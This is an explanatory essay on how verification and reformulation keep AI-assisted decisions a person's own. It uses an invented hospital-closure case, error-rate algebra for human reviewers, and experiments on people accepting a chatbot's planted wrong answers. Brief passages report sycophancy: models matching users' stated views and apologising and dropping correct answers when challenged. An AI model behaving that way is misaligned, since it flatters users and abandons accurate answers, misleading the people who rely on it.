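# How human checks keep AI-assisted decisions under human agency

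## What it means for an AI-assisted decision to remain your own

A person has decision agency when they are the real source of a decision: they set the question, can give the reasons, and could have decided otherwise. Advice has always put some pressure on this agency, since a good adviser changes minds. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, bring that pressure to many more decisions. A user can type in almost any problem, from a diagnosis to a city ordinance, and within seconds have a recommendation with the arguments already written, so they only have to agree.

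Verification and reformulation help keep the decision with the user. Verification means testing a model's answer against something else, such as a source document, a calculation or the user's own prior judgement. Reformulation means changing the question's wording, assumptions, scope or supplied facts to see whether the answer holds or a better question appears.

### The hospital

Suppose that the health director of a thinly populated county must advise the county board on whether to close the county's only hospital. The case and its figures are invented. The hospital has 20 beds and loses $4 million a year. The director asks a language model, "Should we close our rural hospital, given that it loses money every year?" The page-and-a-half reply recommends closure and includes a plan for an outpatient clinic. According to the reply, closure would save $3.5 million a year and add an average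 of 11 minutes to ambulance journeys. She finds it sensible, pastes most of it into a memo and signs the memo.

At the start, she could keep or lose four parts of the decision: choosing the question, judging the evidence, weighing the values, and being responsible for the result.

She lost control of the question almost before she noticed. "Close or not" leaves out options such as an emergency-only unit or sharing surgeons with the next county, and "given that it loses money" frames the problem as financial from the outset. The question is partly hers because she typed those words herself, but she never chose it over another.

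The next check is where the 11-minute figure came from. It may be an average that hides a 35-minute delay in one valley when the pass ices over, which the county ambulance service's logs would show. A director who accepts the figure because it sounds plausible, without opening those logs, has mostly judged the writing rather than the evidence.

Even if every figure is right, someone has to decide how much delay in an emergency the county should accept in return for $3.5 million to spend on clinics that more residents would use. No one can determine that from ambulance logs. A recommendation to close assumes an answer, though the trade-off does not appear in the page and a half.

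An official who gives up the first three things on the list must still answer for the result. In this case, her name is on the memo, and the residents will bring their questions to her. Formally, she is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. Approval without a review that could have changed the output is rubber-stamping. Her memo also lacks provenance, the record of where a claim came from, including whether a model produced it, so the board cannot tell which sentences to question her about.

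### Being the source

The director risks losing what philosophers call sourcehood, which means being the ultimate source of one's own actions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the concept in a set of tests for AI assistants, which found low-to-moderate support for human agency across 25 models. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment. In one group of tests, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on the reply. According to the paper, a model that simply decides may reduce the user's sourcehood. The paper also borrows a "normativity condition" from earlier work on agency, which requires that some norm or value of the person drive the action. A spasm in Parkinson's disease does not meet that condition. The director's case is far less extreme,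 but it would be hard to name the value of hers that drove the closure.

Sourcehood comes from the debate about free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will, a choice can be "up to" someone in the sense that she was able to choose otherwise, or in the sense that she was its source. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt tried to show that someone can be the source of a choice without being able to choose otherwise. In a later version of his thought experiment, a surgeon has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones votes for Clinton unprompted, and the device never activates. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible although he could not have done otherwise; others reject the example. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that responsibility depends on the process behind the action,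 and on whether that same process could have led to a different action given a sufficient reason for one.

That gives "could have decided otherwise" a usable meaning. Nobody forced the director to sign, but she would also have signed an equally well-written reply that recommended keeping the hospital open. And she would still have signed the closure if the true ambulance delays had been twice as long and the reply the same. Her signature depends on the output, and reflects the facts about the hospital only where the output happens to reflect them.

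One objection is that deferring can itself be a response to reasons. A patient who lets the surgeon choose where to cut still decides whether to have the operation. If the director knows that a model has a good record on journey times, she has a reason to accept its estimate of 11 minutes without redoing the work. This seems right, so decision agency comes in degrees and cannot require anyone to rebuild every estimate. A decision to delegate can also be one's own. But the model's record on journey times gives the director no reason to defer to it about what the county ought to care about.

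The manipulation argument is harder to deal with. Another party could arrange for someone to pass any test of sourcehood that a philosopher proposes. In Alfred Mele's version, a goddess designs a zygote so that the man it becomes will commit a murder thirty years later, after proper deliberation and from motives he identifies with. Many people judge that he is not responsible. In the milder office version, the director reads the page and a half, comes to believe all of it, and repeats it fluently at the public meeting. She can give the reasons, but it is unclear whether they are hers. Philosophers have not settled the case of the goddess, and we can't expect a sharp line in the director's case either. A rough practical test is whether she weighed anything that the reply did not supply. This difficulty is also why the definition requires that the person set the question as well as be able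 to give the reasons.

### Accuracy is something else

If closing the hospital is best for the county, the director's memo is accurate, but the decision is still not her own. A colleague in the next county might spend six weeks studying the ambulance logs, hold meetings in every town, and write down the trade-off he is making. His decision would be his own even if he misread a column and closed a hospital that should have stayed open.

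For some decisions, a person should probably settle for accuracy alone. If a model's estimates are better than an official's, she will do harm by insisting on her own, and her agency is of little use to the people in the ambulance. But there are three reasons to want more than accuracy. First, the director got the right answer by a procedure that would not have caught a wrong one, so she can infer little from her success about the next decision. Second, value judgments have no answer key to check the output against. Third, residents can reasonably demand that a public official give reasons she is able to defend and revise. These reasons don't justify protecting agency regardless of the harm, and agency may matter very little on a narrow factual question when the model is well tested.

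### Why good prose is weak evidence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next in the text, then the program picks one, adds it and repeats the process. After "ambulance journeys would rise by an average of", the token "11" may get a high probability because the director supplied data that imply it, or only because similar figures often follow similar phrases. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Many current systems also search the web, run calculations and write out intermediate steps before replying, which helps a good deal, but the token probabilities still don't measure how likely the finished sentence is to be true.

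Hallucination is false content that a model states as fact. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that this content appears in the same fluent and often confident language as the rest of the model's output. They add that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, so training on ratings can reward a confident tone. In a synthesis of about 50 papers, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report that people often treat an output's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy.

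A little arithmetic shows the mistake. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(polished | true) ÷ P(polished | false)

A human consultant's right answers are often much more likely to be polished than the wrong ones, because people who don't know a subject hesitate and misuse its terms. In a made-up example, 60% of a consultant's right answers are polished and 20% of the wrong ones are. The ratio is 3, so polish raises an even chance of being right to 75%. If the figures for a model are 99% and 97%, the ratio is 1.02, and polish raises an even chance only to 50.5%. People learn to treat polish as a sign of knowledge by dealing with other people, for whom it works fairly well.

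Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want, makes the problem worse. Passi and colleagues cite a study of earlier models in which more than 90% of answers to philosophical questions matched the views users had described when introducing themselves. A phrase like "Given that it loses money every year" also hints at the user's view.

### Relying too much and too little

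The director could verify the answer by opening the ambulance logs or by comparing the 11 minutes with an estimate she wrote down beforehand. Asking the model "Are you sure?" does not count as verification by itself, because it tests the answer against more output from the same source. It can also make the answer worse. Passi and colleagues describe models that apologised and dropped correct answers when users challenged them. To reformulate the question, she could delete the clause about money, add the emergency-only unit as an option, or ask what would have to be true for keeping the hospital open to be the better choice. If deleting the clause about money reverses the recommendation, then the recommendation depended on her wording, and she has found a value judgement she did not know she was making.

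Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, or delegating a decision that one should have kept. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. For a single checkable claim, such as the 11 minutes, there are four possibilities:

| | She accepts the figure | She rejects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The figure is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The figure is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

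Reliance here is an act and trust is an attitude, a distinction Ibrahim and colleagues draw carefully. A director facing a deadline may rely on a figure she half doubts. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. It describes how a person came to accept the answer, whichever row of the table the answer falls in.

The table is harder to apply than it looks. Passi and colleagues discuss an example from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time, and unsure on this occasion, accepts the output of a system that is right 99.999% of the time, but this time the system is wrong. Judged by its outcome, this is overreliance, even though accepting the output was a sensible strategy. Whole decisions are even harder to classify, since a page and a half can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next,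 and nobody has the correct answer to "should we close the hospital?" The table also doesn't measure agency, because someone who accepted every output of a perfect system without reading it would always be in the top left-hand cell.

### Older research on machines and advice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised concerns about human checkers in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about chemical plants and flight decks. She argued that designers who distrust human operators automate what they can and leave the operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. Skills decay without use, so even a former expert will be out of practice in an emergency, when the job needs more skill than usual. Monitoring is also hard, because people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on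 a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She called it "an impossible task" for operators to check a computer's decisions when the computer is there because it decides better than they do.

Bainbridge drew her argument from scattered studies of process control, and part of it depends on speed. A county official has weeks to decide, and can do checks that a reactor operator cannot. Her point about skill applies better to the official's work. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Losing the ability to do or judge a task unaided after relying on a system for it is now called deskilling. A director who spent years building hospital budgets may see at once that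 a $3.5 million saving is too large, while a successor without that experience may not.

Research on cockpits and control rooms also described automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. It includes acting on a wrong suggestion and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The director would make the second mistake if she overlooked the icy pass because the reply did not mention it.

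People also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting a model that forecasts better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked participants to forecast how well MBA students had done, or how US states ranked for departing airline passengers, and then to choose whether their own forecast or a statistical model's would determine their pay. In one of the five studies, the choice was between the model and another participant. The model was better throughout. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves, so keeping the decision in their own hands cost them money on average. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that varied this experience, this was true even of people who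 had seen the model beat the human. Participants lost confidence in the model after it made small errors, but mostly kept their confidence in the human after larger ones.

By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found across six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats both aversion and appreciation as real and dependent on context, with aversion often stronger among experts in the field. Feedback may explain part of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, while those who had not seen its forecasts had more confidence in it than in the human. A health director who closes one hospital in her career gets no such repeated feedback, so she probably leans more toward appreciation.

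Psychologists measure how far people move towards advice with the judge-advisor model. The "judge" writes down an estimate, sees the advisor's, and gives a final one:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If the director first guessed 20 extra minutes, read advice of 11 and settled on 17, she moved 3 of the 9 minutes towards the advice, so her weight of advice is one third, which is about typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. Averaging two independent estimates, which is usually more accurate than relying on either alone, would mean a shift of 50%. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) attributes the shortfall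 to people knowing their own reasons for an opinion but not the advisor's. Chatbots give reasons at length, so this cause of discounting may be weaker with them.

The formula also requires an initial estimate, which the director never made. Ibrahim and colleagues object more broadly that chatbot use has no distinct moment at which advice arrives, and that a conversation can shape how a problem is framed long before any recommendation. Some designs restore the initial estimate by requiring people to answer before they see advice. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a term for any design that makes people think before or while they see advice.

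Each kind of evidence on how people keep AI-assisted decisions their own has limits. Theoretical work can show when a human check removes errors, but only under assumptions that real offices may not meet. In experiments, researchers can plant a wrong answer and count who accepts it, but the participants are usually strangers doing small tasks for small sums. Records, interviews and surveys of everyday use cover real decisions but seldom show whether the AI's answer was right. Trials and audits in medicine and law involve real professionals, but on narrow tasks and often with models since replaced by newer ones. Case reports from governments and armed forces cover the gravest decisions but can rarely establish what would have happened without the model.

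## Theory: when a human check catches errors and when it adds them

A person who checks a model's answers will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. The check helps only if this happens less often than the person catches a real mistake. Simple algebra shows that the same check can improve a poor model's answers and make a better model's answers worse.

### One reviewer

Suppose the county health director's office asks a language model 1,000 factual questions in a year, each with a right answer. The model gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer checks a share c of the answers, chosen at random. Among the checked answers, the reviewer corrects each wrong one with probability d and overturns each right one with probability f.

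Take e = 0.10, c = 0.5, d = 0.6 and f = 0.02 as an illustration. The model gives 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones, and the reviewer sees half of each. They fix 30 of the 50 wrong answers and spoil 9 of the 450 right ones. The office ends the year with 100 − 30 + 9 = 79 wrong answers. In general:

remaining error = e(1 − cd) + (1 − e)cf

Here e(1 − cd) is the rate of model errors that remain after review, and (1 − e)cf is the rate of errors that the reviewer adds. With these values, the total error rate is 0.07 + 0.009 = 0.079.

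Now the office buys a better model, with e = 0.02, and keeps the same reviewer. The reviewer sees 10 of the model's 20 wrong answers and fixes 6, but also sees 490 right answers and spoils 9.8 of them on average. The check raises the error rate from 0.02 to 0.0238 because the reviewer, though as careful as before, has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil.

A check helps when it removes more errors than it adds, so when ecd > (1 − e)cf. The c cancels:

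ed > (1 − e)f

Solving for e gives e > f ÷ (d + f), which is 3.2% for this reviewer. Because c cancels, a check that fails this condition cannot reduce errors, however many answers are checked. At e = 0.02, checking every answer instead of half would raise the error rate further, to 0.0276.

The number d covers several steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the overseer has access to the signs of a problem from whether the overseer can notice them. The overseer must then correct the problem. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checking in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and varies the success rates of two steps: the AI flagging suspect cases and people correcting them. When people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if either rate fell from 80% to 60%, and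 21 if either rose to 100%. Which step was weak made no difference, as one would expect if d is roughly the product of the two rates. Even with perfect flagging, the AI could not detect some kinds of error. Ordinary review of unflagged cases could still find errors the AI had missed, and when this was added, 24 or 25 jurisdictions reached the target even at the lower rates.

The probabilities d and f also tend to rise and fall together. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones and their readiness to object. With the same ability, a reviewer who objects more readily will catch more errors but also spoil more right answers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example in which out-of-practice staff catch 21.5% of errors if they raise false alarms on 5% of sound work, and 50.6%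 if they raise them on 20%. If every false alarm overturns a right answer, checking reduces the total number of errors only when more than 19% of the work is wrong at the lower false-alarm rate, or more than 28% at the higher rate.

False alarms can also rise with no gain in detection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as reviewers and varied how detailed a record they saw of the procedure behind a piece of work. The models caught nearly all the planted errors either way, but with more detail they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. This rejection rate stayed flat for some control models. With a false-alarm rate f of 0.21, even a reviewer who misses nothing does harm unless more than about 17% of the work is wrong.

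### Better models need better reviewers

As the AI's error rate e falls, the false-alarm rate that an office can tolerate falls almost in proportion. To improve on the AI alone, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors must wrongly overturn fewer than 6.7% of right answers when e = 0.10, 1.2% when e = 0.02, and 0.06%, or about one in 1,700, when e = 0.001. Few people are that restrained, which is one reason a person with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. Medical trials have compared the two directly.

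The office may still benefit from checking some answers, because an average error rate can hide a lot of variation. Suppose the overall rate is 2%, but a tenth of the questions, perhaps those about mountain roads in winter, have a rate of 11% and the rest have a rate of 1%. Checking everything raises the error rate to 2.8%, while checking only the risky tenth lowers it to 1.5%. The condition applies separately to each group of questions, so an office with a good model should choose which groups to check.

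The office can also reduce f directly, for example by requiring reviewers to show a document that contradicts the model's answer before they change it. Some errors that reviewers correctly suspected but couldn't document would then go uncorrected, but the rule may well be worthwhile when nearly all the answers are right.

### Guess rates are not error rates

An office needs a value for e to apply the condition. The best-known published figures on model reliability are "hallucination rates", which do not measure e.

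The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes one such rate from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know, and it excludes right answers. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

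| Model and effort setting | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% |

A hallucination rate of 59% means that, of the responses that were not right, 59% were wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. About 12% of its answers are therefore wrong, and the remaining 9% are partial answers or refusals, so its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only 58% right but is wrong on about 4%, because it usually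 declines when it does not have the answer.

A model's error rate e depends on the questions it is asked, so the 12% cannot be taken as Claude Fable 5.2's e for every task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, so the remaining questions are harder than most of what an office asks. They also test recall of facts, whereas the director might attach the ambulance logs and ask for an average. The only reliable way for her to estimate e for her own questions is to check a random sample of the answers.

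The guess rate affects d and how much work checking takes. A reviewer can see where a model declined to answer, but has to search for a wrong guess among all the right answers.

### What a check is worth

Checking also takes time. If an error that gets through causes a loss L, checking one answer prevents that loss with probability ed. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worthwhile when edL exceeds its cost. If a wrong figure would cost the county $5,000, checking an answer is worth up to $300 at e = 0.10 and $60 at e = 0.02.

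False alarms reduce these values. If wrongly overturning an answer also costs $5,000, the check gains $210 at e = 0.10 and loses $38 at e = 0.02, before paying the reviewer. Making both kinds of mistake more expensive in proportion doesn't change whether the check gains or loses money before that payment, but higher stakes favour checking when a missed error is worse than a false alarm. At e = 0.02, the check breaks even, apart from the reviewer's time, when a missed error costs about 1.6 times as much as a false alarm. Overlooking the icy pass could kill someone, while wrongly doubting the 11 minutes might waste an afternoon with the logs.

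*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people already make a rough version of this calculation. On this account, overreliance is a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of doing or checking the task against the benefit of a right answer. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when a correct answer earned more money. Explanations of the AI's answer also reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone, but not in easy ones.

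If this account is right, making checks easier will achieve more than telling people to be more careful. It also implies that people may skip worthwhile checks when others would bear the loss, because they weigh their own losses. Suppose a wrong ambulance figure would cost the county $50,000 and the director nothing. At e = 0.02, a check that takes $100 of her time is worth $600 to the county, but she has no selfish reason to do it.

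She may also misjudge e. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which people's reliance on an AI depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and the payoffs. A conscientious official who thinks the model almost never errs will still check too little.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the effect of that mistake when a reviewer can choose how long to search. In the worked example, finding an error that is present takes another five minutes on average, however long the reviewer has already searched. An error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later, while repairing one now takes ten, so each error found saves 590 minutes. The chance that another minute of searching finds an error is roughly one fifth of the share of drafts that still contain one. The search stops being worthwhile once that share falls to 5 ÷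 590, or about 0.85%.

That stopping point does not depend on the initial error rate. If 10% of a model's drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes, and if 2% do, for about four. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review. A better model therefore shortens the review without reducing the errors that remain, until the model's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time. The exact figure depends on Lijo's assumptions about the search, and Lijo also assumes that the reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

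A reviewer who believes the model with the 10% error rate is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who distrusts the model by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. Lijo also tested over-trust with an AI reviewer, so those results aren't direct evidence about people. When given an error rate ten times too low, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

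An office that wants to stop checking altogether first needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, it would need 352 drafts in a row to be checked with no errors found.

### Three signatures

If one reviewer misses 40% of errors, an obvious remedy is to add more reviewers. Suppose three people check every answer, each misses 40% of errors, and their misses are independent. Then 6.4% of errors get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064).

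If all three instead trust the same unsourced report, they all miss the same errors, and 40% of errors get through. The second and third reviewers catch nothing more, although the memo looks just as well reviewed.

Reviewers miss many more errors if they rely on the same source even occasionally. Suppose they work independently on 80% of answers but rely on the same report for the other 20%. They now miss 0.8 × 6.4% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 13% of errors, twice as many as before. Adding reviewers on the same terms could never bring the figure below 8%, because they would all be reading that report. Independence therefore matters more than the number of reviewers. A second reviewer who calls the ambulance dispatcher contributes more than five who reread the memo, and a second AI model that draws on the same web page may contribute nothing. The idea is old in automation research, and Gan and Gan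 cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods of human and automated monitors whose information partly overlaps.

Independent reviewers also raise false alarms independently, so the rule for settling their disagreements matters. The table assumes that each reviewer checks every answer, catches 60% of errors and objects to 2% of right answers.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Right answers overturned | Final error if e = 10% | Final error if e = 2% |
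|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 2% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Three sharing one source | 40% | 2% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Three independent, any one can overturn | 6.4% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Three independent, two must agree | 35% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Giving each of three independent reviewers a veto catches almost every error. But the reviewers also change so many right answers to wrong ones that slightly more wrong answers remain than with a single reviewer. Requiring two of the three to agree catches only a few more errors than a single reviewer would, but it nearly eliminates false alarms and is the only arrangement in the table that improves on the better model. A veto still makes sense where a missed error would be far worse than a false alarm. If all the reviewers rely on the same report, the voting rule makes no difference.

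### Reading an answer and working it out

The director can check the 11-minute figure by rereading the sentence and asking whether it looks right. This catches only errors that look wrong, and 11 minutes looks as sensible as 19 would have. Or she can calculate the delay herself before returning to the memo, using a sample of journeys from the logs and adding the extra distance to the next hospital. If she gets 19 minutes, she will almost certainly notice the conflict.

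*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The participants diligently tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but these checks could not reveal defects that caused no visible failure. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although they were much better at detecting defects in some than in others. In the formula, c can therefore be high while d is close to zero, and the reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to the value of d.

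Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, describe the difference as one between reasoning forward to an answer and reasoning backward from a finished one. In their earlier studies, people often relied on AI recommendations appropriately in easy decisions but overrelied much more in difficult ones, where a recommendation did little to help them understand the problem. Airline pilots told the researchers that they would not blindly trust an AI, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Working backward from a recommendation is a separate task that takes more effort as the decision becomes more complex. The reviewer's d is therefore likely to be lowest where L is highest.

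A person who works out the answer herself can also get it wrong. Suppose the director's calculations are right 90% of the time. She will disagree with nearly every wrong answer from the model, but also with one right answer in ten. If she always uses her own figure, the final error rate is 10% and the model contributes nothing. Her calculation is more useful if she rechecks the logs whenever the two figures differ.

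Checking the answer doesn't help if she asked the wrong question. In the formula, an answer is right if it correctly answers the question she put to the model. She could verify every number in the case for closure and still never consider an emergency-only unit, because "close or not" excluded it. If questions like hers include the best option 70% of the time, even perfect checking cannot lead her to it more than 70% of the time. She can raise that limit only by changing the question.

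### Values, responsibility and learning

The formula also requires a right answer, which a value judgement does not have. For the question of how much ambulance delay the county should accept, e, d and f have no meaning. An office would be misapplying the break-even condition if it used it to decide whether a person should make that choice.

The formula also leaves out responsibility, because it counts a wrong answer the same way whoever caused it. In the example with the better model, removing the reviewer would prevent 3.8 wrong answers a year, but nobody in the office would have examined any of the 1,000. A county might accept slightly more errors to have an official who can explain a decision and change it, but it doesn't get that benefit if the reviewer only signs.

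Finally, the formula treats the reviewer's skill as fixed, but skill depends on practice. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice while they work alongside an automated checker. The better the checker, the less staff skill adds while the checker is running, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The organisation with the weakest checker detects 86.8% in normal operation and 75% when the checker first fails.

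The model does not show that real offices behave this way, but some regulators already guard against the loss of practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. A county office could take a simpler precaution by having its staff answer a few questions each month without AI.

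## Experiments in which people receive wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on how often real people catch a chatbot's errors; the reviewer who caught 60% of a model's errors in the earlier calculation was hypothetical. The experiments included 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where each trial was one person's attempt at one problem. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

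### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Participants worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

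Some participants had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each problem, which they could open or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they left it closed on nearly half of the problems. They were also more confident overall than those working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot was set to be wrong on more of their problems.

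Study 2 added time pressure by giving half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem. Everyone had the chatbot on all but one problem, where the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Participants with the time limit opened the chatbot about as often as the others did and accepted its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). Those who opened it at least twice solved 12.1% of problems when the chatbot was wrong and 71.3% when it was right, far more than the 46.9% that participants without a time limit solved on their own.

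In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without bonuses or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

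| Share of problems answered correctly | Alone | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Bonuses and feedback raised accuracy most among people working alone. Compared with working alone, using a faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with the bonus and feedback and 12 points without them. The unaided figures in Study 3 are based on one problem per person, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that motivated people avoided this loss of accuracy. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped.

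In Study 1, people who opened the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Under the break-even condition for a human check, a reviewer with those rates would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 27% of the time. With the bonus and feedback, the threshold falls to about 16%, which is still a high error rate by current standards.

Across the three studies, participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking, or scored higher on a short intelligence test, were less likely to accept them.

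### Where 80% and 73% come from

Press reports of this research differ on how often people accepted wrong AI answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026) gives 80%, while Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026), in Ars Technica, gives 73.2%.

The paper reports two figures for how often participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers, counting only trials in which they opened the chatbot and it was wrong. The higher figure, 79.8%, is from Study 1 alone. The lower, 73.2%, pools all three studies, including the Study 3 participants with bonuses and feedback, who accepted only 57.9% of wrong answers. Participants overruled the chatbot and got the problem right in 19.7% of the pooled trials, and overruled it but still got the problem wrong in the other 7.1%.

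Neither figure is the share of people misled by a wrong chatbot answer. Participants in Study 1 opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of the faulty problems, so they read and accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of all the faulty problems. Many people also reach the planted answer without help. If the people who opened the chatbot would have got 46% right alone, like everyone else, they must have got about 19% right after reading the wrong answer to bring the overall figure down to 31.5%. By this estimate, the wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about 27 for every 100 times someone read it, and in most of the 80 cases where people accepted it, they would have got the problem wrong anyway.

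### System 3

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, a division Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave propose a System 3, the reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's brain. A person can combine the three in different ways. In cognitive offloading, they hand over part of the problem, as with a calculator, and keep working on it themselves. In cognitive surrender, they glance at the problem and leave the rest to the AI. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, in which the person never thinks about the problem at all.

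A health director who picks a sample of ambulance journeys and has a model add up the times is offloading, whereas pasting the model's memo into her own would be surrender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes much the same distinction between output that supports the user's judgement and output that replaces it.

The distinction is useful, but the experiments measure it only indirectly. Shaw and Nave define surrender by how little a person scrutinises the answer, yet they classify each trial by the answer the person gave. Anyone who accepted a wrong answer counts as surrendering, even if they worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, while someone who copied a right answer without reading it does not. The 73.2% is therefore a good measure of overreliance on these problems but a weaker measure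 of how little people thought.

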